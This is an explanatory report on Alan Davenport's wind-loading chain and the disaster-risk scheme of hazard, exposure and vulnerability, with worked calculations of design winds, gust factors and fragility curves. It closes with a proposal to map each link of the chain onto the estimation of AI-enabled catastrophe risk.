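# The Wind-Loading Chain as a Model for Estimating AI Catastrophe Risk

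## What is the wind-loading chain, and what do hazard, exposure and vulnerability mean?

The wind-loading chain is the method civil engineers use to estimate how wind will affect a building, bridge or mast. It starts with a region's weather and works step by step to the movement of one structure and the limits it must meet. The Canadian engineer Alan Davenport (1932–2009) laid its foundations in the early 1960s. Researchers who study floods, earthquakes and other disasters divide risk in a comparable way, into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Both schemes are candidates for quantifying the harm that artificial intelligence could enable.

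Before Davenport, designers treated the wind as a steady push. They measured pressure and drag on a small model in a smooth stream of air, then used those measurements and a single design wind speed to calculate a fixed force. Some building codes were even cruder. T. R. Witcher, in *Force of Nature* (2019), a history for the magazine of the American Society of Civil Engineers, reports that New York City once required designers to assume a constant load of 20 pounds per square foot above 200 feet and no wind load below that height.

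In *The Application of Statistical Concepts to the Wind Loading of Structures* (1961), Davenport identified two problems with treating the strongest gust as a steady wind, a method designers believed at least erred on the safe side. The first was that their figure came without a probability, so they could not tell an owner whether to expect such a load once in ten years or once in a thousand. The second was that a purely static theory could not predict how a flexible structure would respond. Gusts that arrive in time with the natural sway of a tall tower or a long bridge build up its motion, as well-timed pushes do on a swing. Davenport worked through two structures with similar aerodynamic properties, a slender lamp standard of the kind found at football grounds and a stiff water tower. In the same wind, resonance amplified the lamp's deflection considerably and the tower's hardly at all,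 so a single pressure from a table could not be right for both.

The model tests were suspect too, because they generally did not match the few measurements on full-size structures. Davenport concluded that the "chain of reasoning" from general knowledge of the climate to structural distress had gaps, partly because data were missing and partly because the mathematics of gusts was difficult.

*Nomination of Boundary Layer Wind Tunnel Laboratory* (Zaitsoff, King and Bartlett, 2018) lists the five current links of the chain. The wind climate is the statistical record of how hard and how often the wind blows in a region. The influence of terrain is how the ground upwind changes that wind before it reaches the structure. A city slows the wind near the surface and makes it more turbulent, while open water leaves it fast and fairly smooth. Aerodynamic effects are the pressures and forces that the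 arriving wind produces on a structure of a given shape. Dynamic effects are the vibrations that those forces cause, which can raise the load well above its steady value. Criteria are the limits set on the result for the safety of the structure, the comfort of the people inside it and the usability of the ground around it. The order matters because each link uses the result of the one before it.

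*Wind Design of Tall Buildings* (Abu-Zidan, Mendis and colleagues, 2022) traces the chain to Davenport's 1961 doctoral thesis, while other accounts trace it to his paper of the same year. In 1965 Davenport opened a wind tunnel at the University of Western Ontario, the first built to test civil engineering structures in turbulent air like that near the ground. Zaitsoff and colleagues record that the International Association for Wind Engineering made "Alan G. Davenport Wind Loading Chain" an official term in 2011. The chain is still in daily use, and *Wind Effects on Buildings and Their Environment* (Stathopoulos and Alrawashdeh, 2026) organises a review of forty years of research around it.

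In *Thunderstorm Downbursts and Wind Loading of Structures*, the wind engineer Solari (2020) calls the chain "a sort of straitjacket". Davenport built it for large weather systems, in which the average wind holds steady for between ten minutes and an hour. A thunderstorm can send a column of cold air to the ground and be over in minutes, and in many places such storms produce the rare, extreme winds that matter most for design. Engineers still calculate the load with Davenport's model because they have not agreed on an equally simple one for thunderstorms. Davenport had seen the difficulty by 1967 and suggested that engineers might eventually treat thunderstorms separately. The chain therefore assumes a particular kind of damaging event, and a user who fills in every link carefully can still be assuming the wrong kind.

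### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers take a wider view than Davenport did. They estimate what a whole town or country could lose, and they divide that estimate into hazard, exposure and vulnerability.

A hazard is a potential source of harm. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* includes human activities as well as natural processes, so the term can apply to technology. Analysts describe a hazard by where it strikes, how strong it is and how often it occurs, according to *Disaster risk assessment* from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR). Exposure is what the hazard can reach. UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017) lists people, housing, infrastructure and other assets in hazard-prone areas, and a simple count of them is often an adequate measure. UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) defines vulnerability as the physical, social, economic or environmental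 conditions that make those people and assets more susceptible to a hazard's impact.

Take a town on a river. The hazard is a flood that puts a metre of water over the low ground, with a chance of 1 in 50 in any year. The exposure is the 400 houses that stand there, worth $200,000 each, or $80 million together. A metre of water destroys 30 percent of the value of such a house, and that fraction is the vulnerability. In its simplest form, risk is the product of the three:

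risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability = 1/50 per year × $80 million × 0.3 = $480,000 per year

The town can act on any of the factors. A higher embankment makes the flood rarer, a ban on building keeps more houses off the low ground, and raised wiring and tiled floors reduce the damage to existing houses. Halving any one factor halves the risk, and if any factor is zero, there is no risk.

Wind engineers use "exposure" to mean how open or sheltered a site is to the wind, not how many people or houses are in the wind's path. This terrain exposure is part of the second link of the wind-loading chain.

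The official definition of disaster risk does not require multiplying hazard, exposure and vulnerability. UNDRR's *Disaster risk* calls risk "a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity", where capacity means people's ability to cope. Calling risk a function means only that it depends on these four things. UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015), published by the same office under its earlier name, leaves out capacity and also does not specify the form of the function.

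To multiply by vulnerability, an analyst needs it as a number. A definition based on "conditions" doesn't give one, but an older definition does. ITC, a Dutch institute for earth observation, reproduces a 1991 definition from the UN's disaster relief office, UNDRO, which describes vulnerability as the degree of loss from an event of a given magnitude, on a scale from 0 (no damage) to 1 (total damage). This works well for flooded houses, but less well for the broader senses of vulnerability that ITC also lists, such as a group's capacity to anticipate a disaster and recover from it. That capacity has no obvious scale from 0 to 1, so the analyst has to invent one or leave it out.

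People who work on existential risk also use these terms. The EA Forum, a discussion site many of them use, has a short reference entry, *Hazards, vulnerabilities, and exposure*, that adopts all three and points to a 2018 paper by Liu, Lauta and Maas that applies two of them to threats to humanity as a whole. The entry defines exposure more loosely than the UN does, as the way a hazard interacts with a society's vulnerabilities. This makes exposure overlap with vulnerability, which the UN definition keeps separate, so an analyst who multiplied the two would count some of the same factors twice.

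A real river produces floods of many depths. Suppose that once in 500 years the water rises two metres, reaches 1,000 houses worth $200 million, and destroys 60 percent of their value. That flood causes $120 million of damage, or $240,000 a year on average. Adding the $480,000 a year from the shallower flood gives a total of $720,000 a year. This is the expected harm, the average harm per year with each outcome weighted by its probability. Exposure and vulnerability both rose with the depth of the water, so the analyst has to multiply hazard, exposure and vulnerability for each size of flood and then add the results. Multiplying an average depth by an average damage would usually give the wrong answer.

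Expected harm is convenient because it is a single figure in dollars or lives, and it is also easy to mistake for the loss in a typical year. The town's expected harm is $720,000 a year, but in nearly every year it loses nothing, and once in a long while it loses $24 million or $120 million. Another town with the same expected harm might lose $720,000 every year and budget for it.

The wind-loading chain therefore only partly overlaps with the disaster researcher's product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Wind climate and terrain describe the hazard at a site. Aerodynamic and dynamic effects describe how one structure responds to it, which is part of what determines vulnerability. The chain has no term for exposure, the number of buildings in the wind, because the engineer considers only one building. Its fourth link gives a load or a movement, which still has to be converted into a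 loss.

### Three things called a chain

The word "chain" refers to three different calculations, and confusing them can make a risk estimate badly wrong.

In the wind calculation, the links are physical multipliers. The engineer takes a wind speed for the region, scales it for the ground upwind, converts it into a pressure using a coefficient for the building's shape, and scales the effect for gusts. A multiplier can be below one, as when a suburb lowers the average wind speed, or above one, as when resonance raises the building's response. The result is a load in physical units. Probability enters mainly at the start, when the engineer decides how rare a wind to design for.

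A chain of events works with probabilities instead. Suppose a burglar has to pick a lock, get past an alarm and open a safe. The chance of success is

P(lock) × P(alarm, given the lock) × P(safe, given the lock and the alarm)

Each factor, called a step probability, is the probability that one step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. If each is one half, the burglar succeeds one time in eight. No step probability can exceed one, so an extra step can never raise the answer. The result therefore depends on how finely the analyst divides the plan. With every step at 80 percent, a plan divided into ten steps has about an 11 percent chance of success, while the same plan divided into three has about a 51 percent chance.

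Both of these are multiplicative chains, which are estimates made by multiplying successive factors. The flood calculation is also a multiplicative chain, and its factors are different kinds of quantity (a probability per year, a sum of money and a fraction).

In the proverb, a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, so its strength is the minimum of the links' strengths, not their product. Similarly, straps and bolts hold a house's roof to its walls and its walls to the foundation, and in a gale the house fails first at the weakest of these connections. Doubling the strength of any other connection doesn't make the house stronger.

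Abu-Zidan and colleagues apply the proverb to the wind-loading chain and write that the weakest link dictates the strength of the whole prediction. This is sound advice on where to spend effort, because precise wind-tunnel data cannot make up for a bad estimate of the climate. Taken literally, though, it understates the uncertainty of the prediction, because errors accumulate when factors are multiplied. If four independent factors are each uncertain by 20 percent, their product is uncertain by about 40 percent.

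### The last link is a test

The criteria, last on Davenport's list, are limits for checking a structure's predicted response, rather than another factor to multiply. *The Dependence of Wind Loads on Meteorological Parameters* (Davenport, 1967) applies them to a long suspension bridge. The engineer plots how many times a year the bridge will reach each level of response, from once in a century to a million times a year, and draws the limits for fatigue and deflection on the same chart. The bridge stays serviceable as long as its curve lies within those limits. Many of the limits concern problems less severe than collapse. Davenport judged that repeated moderate loads were more likely than one exceptional storm to make a structure unserviceable, by causing metal fatigue, settling foundations, cracked plaster or sway that frightens people on the upper floors.

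Abu-Zidan and colleagues give typical limits on how far the top of a tall building may move, ranging from 1/600 to 1/400 of its height. For a 240-metre tower, that is 40 centimetres under the stricter limit and 60 under the looser one. If the calculated movement is 50 centimetres, the tower fails the stricter limit and meets the looser one, but the choice of limit doesn't change how far it moves.

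The criteria also affect the start of the chain, because they determine which wind the engineer uses there. Australian rules require most buildings to survive a wind with a return period of 500 to 1,000 years, where the return period is the average time between winds that exceed a given speed. For everyday serviceability, the required return period is only 25 years.

A building can also pass the test and still have expected harm. Stathopoulos and Alrawashdeh describe a design study of two steel office buildings in Montreal, of 12 and 16 storeys. Both met the criteria for safety against collapse in wind and earthquakes, but still had expected economic losses, more of them from wind than from earthquakes. Further multiplication cannot determine whether losses of that size are tolerable, so someone has to decide.

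An analyst might be able to estimate AI-enabled harm with a similar chain, running from what a system can do, through the people and systems it can reach, to the damage they suffer. The estimate could be wrong where AI differs from wind. Davenport had decades of weather-station readings, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a return period. A person attacking with the help of AI may also seek out the weakest target, which wind does not do.

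## How does the chain turn wind records into a load on a building?

Davenport's 1961 paper starts with wind speeds recorded at weather stations and ends with the largest deflection expected of a structure in a severe storm. Most of the steps are multiplications, and they are easiest to follow for a single site. The climate figures below come from the paper's closing example.

### From yearly records to a design wind

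A designer who wants the once-in-50-years wind has a practical problem, because few weather stations have run long enough to record several such storms. Engineers get round this by taking the strongest wind of each year, fitting a standard curve to those yearly maxima and reading the rare speeds off the curve. Davenport used fits that Shellard had made in 1958 from anemometer records in the British Isles. The curve is the extreme-value distribution, which gives the probability that the strongest wind of a year stays below a speed V:

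P(V) = exp(−e^(−a(V − U)))

U is the most common value of the yearly maximum, and 1/a measures how widely the yearly maxima vary. Both are speeds.

If a speed has a return period of r years, the chance of exceeding it in any one year is 1/r, so P(V) equals 1 − 1/r. Solving for V gives

V = U + (1/a) × [−ln(−ln(1 − 1/r))]

For return periods above ten years the expression in square brackets is very close to the natural logarithm of r, and the formula shortens to

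V = U + (1/a) ln r

Davenport drew a map of the British Isles with contours for U and 1/a, so a designer could read both numbers for any site. Where U is 80 mph and 1/a is 8 mph, the 50-year wind is 80 + 8 × 3.91, or about 111 mph.

Because the formula contains a logarithm, rarer winds are only moderately faster. Each doubling of the return period adds 5.5 mph at this site, so the 100-year wind is about 117 mph and the 1,000-year wind about 135 mph. The name "50-year wind" misleads people, because a building that stands for 50 years has a 64 percent chance of being hit by a wind at least that fast.

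The fit depends on the quality of the sample. By 1967 Davenport was openly stating the premise that past wind statistics will represent the future. Using one maximum per year can also cause problems, because storms often come in clusters. One year may bring two great storms, only one of which is counted, while a quiet year contributes a weak maximum that has little to do with great storms. The International Organization for Standardization's *Wind actions on structures* (2009) recommends instead using every independent storm above a chosen speed, with a separate sample for each type of storm.

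### From the wind aloft to the pressure at the site

The 111 mph wind blows high above the site, at what meteorologists call the gradient height, where friction with the ground no longer slows the air. Davenport described the slowing below that height with a power law:

V(z) = V(gradient) × (z / gradient height)^α

Here z is the height of interest, and the exponent α is larger for rougher ground. He reduced all terrain to three types. The table gives his values for each, along with the resulting speed at 300 feet when the wind aloft is 111 mph. The drag coefficient K measures how strongly the ground drags on the air and is used to calculate gusts.

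| Ground upwind | Exponent α | Gradient height | Drag coefficient K | Speed at 300 feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 0.16 | 900 feet | 0.005 | 93 mph |
| Wooded country and suburbs | 0.28 | 1,300 feet | 0.015 | 74 mph |
| City centres | 0.40 | 1,700 feet | 0.050 | 56 mph |

The terrain multiplier is (300/900)^0.16, or 0.84, for open country and (300/1,700)^0.40, or 0.50, for the city. The wind from the same storm is therefore about 40% slower at the city site.

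Weather station records confirmed the sheltering effect. In 1967 Davenport compared 50-year winds from city offices and airports in the United States. Boston's figure was 72 mph in the city and 103 mph at the airport. The city anemometer stood 188 feet up and the airport's 63 feet, so the city figure should have been the higher one if terrain made no difference. In New Orleans, the city speed averaged 60 percent of the airport speed across 132 occasions of high wind, although the city instrument was again the higher of the two. The exponents he collected for ten cities ranged from 0.25 to 0.45, so 0.40 is a round figure for a varied group of places.

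Wind pressure depends on the square of the speed:

pressure = ½ × air density × speed²

With an air density of 1.25 kilograms per cubic metre, the mean pressure is about 1,090 pascals (23 pounds per square foot) at the open site and about 390 pascals (8 pounds per square foot) at the city site. Pressure is proportional to the square of speed, so a 1.7-fold difference in speed produces a 2.8-fold difference in pressure. For the same reason, an engineer who overestimates the speed by 10 percent overestimates the pressure by 21 percent.

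### From a steady wind to a gusty one

These pressures come from wind speeds averaged over an hour, but a structure has to survive the worst few seconds of that hour. *The background to the modern design of wind-sensitive structures* (Anthony, 1970) compares the problem to an aircraft taxiing over a rough runway. The undercarriage passes some of the bumps on to the wings, and the wing tips move in a pattern that resembles the ground without copying it. To predict this motion, an engineer has to know how rough the runway is and how strongly the aircraft passes on each kind of bump.

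For wind, the roughness of the runway corresponds to the gust spectrum, a curve that shows how much of the variation in wind speed comes from slow fluctuations and how much from fast ones. Davenport proposed one formula for all strong winds:

n S(n) / V₁² = 4K x² / (1 + x²)^(4/3), where x = 4,000 n / V₁

S(n) is the strength of the fluctuations at a frequency of n cycles per second, and V₁ is the mean speed in feet per second at the standard height of 33 feet. Adding up the contributions from all frequencies gives the turbulence intensity, which is the standard deviation of the wind speed divided by its mean:

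turbulence intensity = 2.45 × √K × (z / 33)^(−α)

At 100 feet this comes to 0.145 over open country and 0.35 in a city.

Davenport then worked through his two structures, the flexible arc-lamp standard and the stiff water tower. When swaying freely, the lamp completes one cycle every two seconds and the tower completes five cycles every second. He gave both the same damping, which is the rate at which their vibrations die away. For each frequency, he multiplied the gust spectrum by an aerodynamic factor to convert fluctuations in wind speed into fluctuations in force. This factor falls towards zero for gusts much smaller than the structure, because their pushes on different parts of it tend to cancel. He then multiplied the result by a mechanical factor, which is largest at the structure's natural frequency, and measured the area under the resulting curve to get the variance of the deflection.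 The chain thus multiplies within each frequency and then adds across frequencies, as the flood estimate did with depths of water.

The calculation used a mean wind of 100 feet per second, or 68 mph. At that speed, gusts that match the lamp's natural frequency are 200 feet long and carry plenty of energy, while gusts that match the tower's are only 20 feet long and carry very little. Resonance multiplied the variance of the lamp's deflection by about six and left the tower's almost unchanged.

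The gust factor turns this into a single multiplier. It is the ratio of the largest deflection expected in an hour to the mean deflection:

gust factor = 1 + g × (standard deviation of deflection / mean deflection)

The factor g is the number of standard deviations by which the largest value in the hour is likely to exceed the mean. Davenport obtained 4.22 for the lamp and 4.25 for the tower. The standard deviation of the deflection, as a fraction of its mean, was 4.88 times the turbulence intensity for the lamp and 2.05 times for the tower. Without resonance, one would expect a ratio near 2, because force is proportional to the square of wind speed, so a 1 percent change in speed changes the force by about 2 percent. For the lamp in open country, the gust factor is therefore 1 + 4.22 × 4.88 × 0.145, or 3.99.

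| Gust factor at 100 feet | Open country | City |
|---|---|---|
| Arc-lamp standard | 3.99 | 8.23 |
| Water tower | 2.26 | 4.31 |

The last figure looks like an arithmetic error, because Davenport's inputs give about 4.1. The discrepancy does not affect the comparison. The flexible lamp needs a gust factor nearly 1.8 times that of the stiff tower in the same open-country wind.

Terrain affects both the mean pressure and the gust factor, and the two effects partly cancel. At 100 feet, the mean pressure over open country is 4.8 times that in the city. But the lamp's gust factor is about twice as large in the city, so its peak load over open country is only 2.3 times its peak load in the city. An engineer who updated the terrain exponent but ignored the change in turbulence would overestimate how much shelter a city provides.

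Some inputs were rough. Davenport had measured forces on flat plates in a flow whose speed rose and fell uniformly, and he admitted to "a certain amount of guess work" in adapting those results to real turbulence.

### The formula in modern codes

Building codes reduce all this to a short product. ISO's *Wind actions on structures* (1997), the first edition of the international standard, gives the wind force per unit area as

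w = q_ref × C_exp × C_fig × C_dyn

The reference pressure q_ref describes the regional climate. The exposure factor C_exp adjusts this pressure for height, the roughness of the ground and the shape of any hills. The shape factor C_fig is the ratio of the pressure on the structure's surface to the pressure of the oncoming wind. The dynamic factor C_dyn allows for gusts and the structure's vibration.

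The site from Davenport's example fits this form once the wind speed aloft is converted to the speed at the usual reference height of 33 feet over open country, which is about 66 mph. Suppose a structure at 300 feet has a shape factor of 1.3 (an invented value) and responds to gusts as the water tower did.

| Factor | Open country | City |
|---|---|---|
| Reference pressure | 537 pascals | 537 pascals |
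| Exposure factor | 2.03 | 0.72 |
| Shape factor | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Dynamic factor | 2.06 | 2.97 |
| Design pressure | about 2,920 pascals | about 1,490 pascals |

The reference pressure is the same in both columns because the two sites share a climate. The mean pressures differ by a factor of 2.8, but the design pressures, which allow for gusts, differ by a factor of about two.

Other codes divide the same calculation at different points. In *Eurocode 1* (2005), from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), the engineer adds the gusts to the mean wind to get a peak pressure, then multiplies this by a force coefficient, a structural factor and an area. The 2009 edition of the ISO standard applies the exposure factor to the speed and then squares the result, whereas the 1997 edition applied it directly to the pressure. A designer who copied an exposure factor of 0.72 from the older format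 into the newer one would square it by mistake and get 0.52.

The product does not include every effect. For example, ISO requires a separate check for instability, in which a structure's own motion creates forces that increase the motion.

### Why engineers may multiply the factors

Multiplying the factors in the chain gives a meaningful result only if each factor describes the wind that the previous factors have produced. Wind engineers do this by measuring every factor relative to a stated reference condition. The National Academies' *The Nature of Wind* explains that a measured wind speed depends on the height of the anemometer, the averaging time and the terrain upwind, so engineers must adjust records from different stations to a common standard before comparing them. The adjustments rest on assumptions about how wind varies with height and time, and they can introduce bias.

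Using the wrong averaging time can by itself more than double the calculated pressure. According to ISO, the strongest three-second gust in an hour over open country is about 1.53 times the hourly mean at the standard height. If a designer enters a gust speed where the method expects an hourly mean, and then multiplies by a gust factor, the calculation counts gusts twice and the pressure is too high by a factor of 1.53², or about 2.3.

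For the same reason, factors from different codes cannot be compared until their reference conditions are known. Davenport's gust factor for the water tower in open country is 2.26, while the current American code allows 0.85 for any rigid building. The American figure is below one because it multiplies a pressure already based on a three-second gust, and the strongest gust does not strike all of a large building at once.

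Reference conditions make the factors compatible, but separating climate from terrain also needs a physical reason. Davenport pointed out in 1967 that the gradient wind blows too high for the local ground to affect it, so changing the terrain at the site doesn't change the first link, the wind climate. He had already shown in 1961 that terrain's effect on gusts, relative to the mean speed, is the same in weak and strong winds. When he divided the gust spectrum by the square of the mean speed, the result depended on height and terrain but not on wind speed. If a city makes the wind vary by 35 percent at 100 feet in a 60 mph storm, it does the same in a 110 mph storm. Otherwise, each terrain would need a different gust table for every wind speed.

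This regularity comes from how strong winds become turbulent. Anthony identifies the mechanical mixing of air passing over the ground as the main source of turbulence, and that mixing increases in proportion to wind speed.

The distinction between "mean wind" and "gusts" also has a physical basis. In his 1967 paper, Davenport reproduced measurements of how wind speed fluctuates over periods ranging from a second to a month. The fluctuations were strong at periods of about four days, due to passing weather systems, and about one minute, due to gusts. He compared the two to tides and waves on the sea. There was very little fluctuation at periods in between, around half an hour. Because of this gap, an engineer can average the wind over 10 or 20 minutes and be fairly confident that the average reflects the weather and the remainder reflects the gusts. If the fluctuations were spread evenly over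 all periods, any averaging time would be arbitrary, and the gust factor would depend heavily on the choice.

Davenport knew that the separation was incomplete at the dynamic link. A structure sways at a fixed frequency, but gusts of a given length pass it more quickly in a faster wind. The lamp resonates with 200-foot gusts when the wind blows at 100 feet per second and with 100-foot gusts at 50 feet per second, so its true gust factor changes with wind speed. The largest gust response in an hour also varies by chance. A strict calculation would combine the probability of each mean wind with the probability of each peak response in that wind.

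Davenport treated the gust factor as constant because he judged the labour of varying it "hardly justified". To be safe, he calculated it at whichever expected extreme wind speed produced the most amplification. He also had some evidence that the shortcut was harmless, because the ratio of measured peak gusts to mean winds was roughly constant across all return periods.

A constant gust factor simplifies the treatment of probability because the designer chooses how rare a wind to design for, and every later factor is a fixed number. This assumes, as CEN states in a note, that the coefficients are chosen so that the calculated load is no more likely to be exceeded than the basic wind, which has a 1-in-50 chance of being exceeded each year. If a designer instead set the wind, the shape factor and the gust factor each at a value with a 1-in-50 chance of being exceeded, and the three varied independently,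 all three values would be exceeded together only once in 125,000 trials.

Recent wind-tunnel work has found a weakness in the American code's method of multiplying a mean pressure coefficient by a gust factor. The code separates the two partly because engineers in the 1960s had instruments that could mainly measure mean loads, according to Guo et al. (2025) in *Methodology for Obtaining Aerodynamic Coefficients for Unified Wind Loading Provisions*, so they had to work out the effect of gusts from theory.

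*Assessment of the Main Wind Force Resisting System Provisions of ASCE/SEI 7-22* (Kopp, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the method's results with wind-tunnel data for 50 building shapes. The code underestimated the total sideways force at the base of mid-rise and high-rise shapes by up to 30 percent, but tended to err on the safe side for low buildings. The mean coefficients were mostly reasonable, and the problem was in the gust factor. The theory behind that factor assumes that load fluctuations follow a bell curve and peak at 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. On the low buildings, the peaks were typically 4.5 to 5.5 standard deviations above the mean, because the building itself creates eddies as the wind separates from its edges. The gust factor therefore depends partly on the building's shape, which the formula accounts for in a different factor.

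Multiplying the mean response by a gust factor also fails when that mean is zero. Kareem and Zhou (2003), in *Gust loading factor*, give the example of a cantilever bridge whose main mode of vibration is asymmetrical. The mean wind produces no net displacement in that mode, but gusts still shake the bridge, so any gust factor wrongly gives a response of zero. The 2009 ISO standard offers the alternative of adding the fluctuating force to the mean force instead of scaling the mean. Kareem and Zhou also warn that engineers derive the gust factor from a structure's displacement and then apply it to everything else. It predicts displacement accurately but other effects, such as the shear force at the base, less well.

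### From load to failure

A component fails when the load on it exceeds its resistance, so a design pressure of 2,920 pascals is not enough to determine whether anything will break. Resistance also varies, and Anthony mentions window panels and floor slabs, which differ in strength from one supposedly identical unit to the next. A given wind will therefore break some panels but not others.

Engineers describe this with a fragility curve, which gives the probability of failure at each strength of the hazard. It is close to zero in ordinary winds, rises steeply over some range of speeds and levels off near one. To find the yearly probability of failure, the analyst divides the possible winds into bands, multiplies the probability of each band by the fragility in that band, and adds the results:

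P(failure in a year) = sum over all bands of P(wind in the band) × P(failure, given that wind)

Suppose three wind-speed bands matter for a particular roof, and each band's yearly probability is the chance that the year's strongest wind falls in it. The numbers are invented.

| Strongest wind of the year | Yearly probability | Probability of failure in that wind | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
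| Severe | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.0010 |
| Extreme | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.0010 |
| Total | 0.122 | | 0.0021 |

The roof has a 0.0021 chance of failing in any given year, or about 1 in 480. This gives it about a 10 percent chance of failing over 50 years.

Multiplying a single number for the hazard by a single number for the fragility can give the wrong probability of failure. The total probability of a damaging wind is 0.122, and the simple average of the three failure probabilities is 0.184. Their product is about 0.022, which is more than ten times too high. The simple average gives the extreme wind the same weight as the strong wind, although the strong wind is 50 times as common. Using the fragility for the most common band instead gives 0.122 × 0.001, or about 0.0001, which is 17 times too low.

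A single product can still give the right answer if the analyst weights each failure probability by how often its wind occurs. The weighted average here is 0.0172, and 0.122 × 0.0172 is 0.0021. But calculating that average requires the whole table, so the shortcut saves no work. The average is also valid only for the current climate. If extreme winds became twice as common, the average would rise even though the roof was no weaker, and the overall failure probability would rise from 0.0021 to 0.0031.

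Davenport used the same structure in 1967 for a building's response to wind rather than its collapse. He proposed mapping the response across the wind speeds and directions the building was likely to meet, and combining that map with the frequency of each wind at the site. This gave a distribution of deflections or stresses to compare with the design criteria. Replacing the response in each wind with the probability of failure in that wind turns his method into the fragility calculation.

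The table's figures for the rarest winds are the hardest to estimate. The extreme wind has a yearly chance of only 1 in 500, yet it accounts for nearly half of the roof's risk. Few weather records are long enough to establish how often it occurs, and the load formula is also least reliable for such winds. ISO cautions that its equivalent static loads assume a structure that springs back when the wind drops, but a structure close to failure may already be bending permanently. If the probability of failure in the extreme wind were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the roof's yearly risk would rise from 0.0021 to 0.0029.

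## What in AI corresponds to each link of the chain?

Each link of Davenport's chain has a rough counterpart in AI. This report proposes the pairing below, which is not an established method. The closest published breakdowns of AI risk borrow from disaster research rather than wind engineering.

| Link | In wind engineering | In AI | What to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind climate | How often winds of each speed blow | How often people attempt something dangerous with AI, or AI systems fail dangerously, and how serious each case is | Attempts or failures per year, by strength |
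| Terrain | How the ground upwind changes the wind | Release conditions and safeguards | Share of attempts that get through, by strength |
| Aerodynamic effects | How hard the wind presses on a given shape | How the target meets the attack | Chance of damage, and the loss at the first target |
| Dynamic effects | How vibration amplifies the load | How connected systems amplify the damage | Total loss divided by the loss at the first target |
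| Criteria | Limits on movement, stress and discomfort | A limit on tolerable risk | Nothing: someone has to choose the figure |

### The case for each row

A wind climate lists wind speeds and how often each occurs. Its AI counterpart also has to list events and their frequencies, rather than model capabilities. A capability is a source of hazard, as a warm ocean is a source of hurricanes, but it has no yearly frequency until someone uses the model or the model acts. A model that solves 80 percent of a set of hacking exercises might lead to no attacks next year if the developer keeps the model on its own computers, and thousands if anyone can use it.

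*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines the hazard differently, as the capability itself, because the capability is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for good or harm. In its biological weapons case, the hazard is a model with the relevant skills, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass casualties. These definitions suit the way AI companies test their models. But if risk is calculated as a product, the first factor has to come from Chin's event, because only the event has a frequency.

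Chin also distinguishes models that succeed at something people don't want from models that fail at something people do want. The two kinds of event probably need separate records, just as wind engineers separate thunderstorm records from those of large weather systems. The rate of criminal misuse would be a poor guide to how often an AI system makes a dangerous mistake.

Terrain corresponds to how a model is released and the safeguards that come with that release. Downloadable weights, the files of numbers that make up a model, are like open water, because anyone can run the model and remove its refusals. Public access through the developer's service is more like a suburb, because the developer can watch for abuse and close accounts. Access limited to vetted users is like the middle of a city.

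In Davenport's chain, a city slows the average wind but makes it gustier. Safeguards may similarly reduce the number of people who succeed in misusing a model while raising their average skill. Suppose 900 novices and 100 professionals try to misuse a model, and its safeguards stop 90 percent of the novices but only 10 percent of the professionals. Ninety of each get through. That is 82 percent fewer people than tried, but half of them are professionals, up from a tenth. An analyst who accounted for the smaller number but not the higher average skill would underestimate the remaining danger.

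Climate and terrain are harder to separate in AI than in wind engineering. Opening a model to the public creates attempts that nobody could have made before, whereas a suburb does not alter the wind high above it. An engineer would deal with this by fixing a reference condition. Building codes quote wind speeds over open country, and an AI analyst could similarly count the attempts that would occur if the model were public and unguarded, then scale down for the actual safeguards. If the model was never public and unguarded, the analyst would have to guess that count.

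The aerodynamic row is easier to match to AI. The same wind puts different pressures on a flat wall and a rounded one. Likewise, the same malicious program may do little to a hospital that installs security updates and keeps offline copies of its records, but may shut down one that does neither. Engineers measure the effect of shape in a wind tunnel. The nearest equivalent is a security exercise in which hired testers attack a replica of the target's network, although it covers only the attacks the testers think of.

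In the dynamic row, connections between systems amplify the harm. A break-in at one shop's computers may affect only that shop, but a break-in at the company that supplies payment software to 2,000 shops can close all of them. The ability to isolate a fault and recover from it works like damping in a structure.

Amplification can also happen around a single person. *AI-Related Risk* (Schiaffonati, Chiffi and Zanotti, 2026), a lecture at TU Wien, describes a device that learns one patient's glucose patterns and controls an insulin pump. When the patient develops another illness that changes those patterns, the device gives the wrong dose, which speeds up the complications of diabetes. Because the people involved rely on the device, they watch it less closely, which makes the patient more vulnerable to its errors. Examining each risk separately would miss most of this amplification.

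The last row is again a test, not a factor. A usable limit needs a quantity and a period, such as a maximum yearly chance of exceeding a given number of deaths or dollars. Some AI laws already contain thresholds of harm.

### What disaster research has contributed

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) uses the familiar product, Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, but only as a "notional equation" in which the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". A longer version divides by the ability to cope. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) also includes a fourth component, response. None of these formulations requires numerical values.

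Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, applied the three components to AI in general, partly to think about the European Union's AI Act, which regulates systems by their level of risk. Their companion paper, *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (2024), gives an example for each. An AI system that manages road traffic is risky because of the hazard, since a malfunction can kill. A recommender system, which chooses what people see on a large social network, may do each user little harm, but it reaches many people, so its risk comes from exposure. A robot that helps care for elderly people is risky because its users are vulnerable.

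A list of hazards would have put the traffic system at the top and might have left out the other two. Schiaffonati and colleagues point out that recommender systems were absent from the Act's high-risk list until amendments in June 2023. The components also suggest different remedies. A regulator can withdraw a dangerous product, limit how many people it reaches, or protect the people least able to cope with it.

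Zanotti and colleagues write that a high level of hazard seems enough to label some systems high-risk, whatever their exposure and vulnerability. This conflicts with calculating risk as hazard times exposure times vulnerability, which would give a dangerous system that reaches nobody a risk of zero. Their rule makes sense for a regulator deciding which systems deserve scrutiny, because exposure can grow quickly after a release, but it would give wrong answers if used to calculate risk.

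They also doubt that an analyst can fill in the components for general-purpose systems, which people can adapt to tasks the developer never planned for. They see no clear way to estimate, before such a system is in wide use, how likely it is that somebody will trick it into writing malicious software, even though anyone can foresee this misuse. The wind climate row has the same problem.

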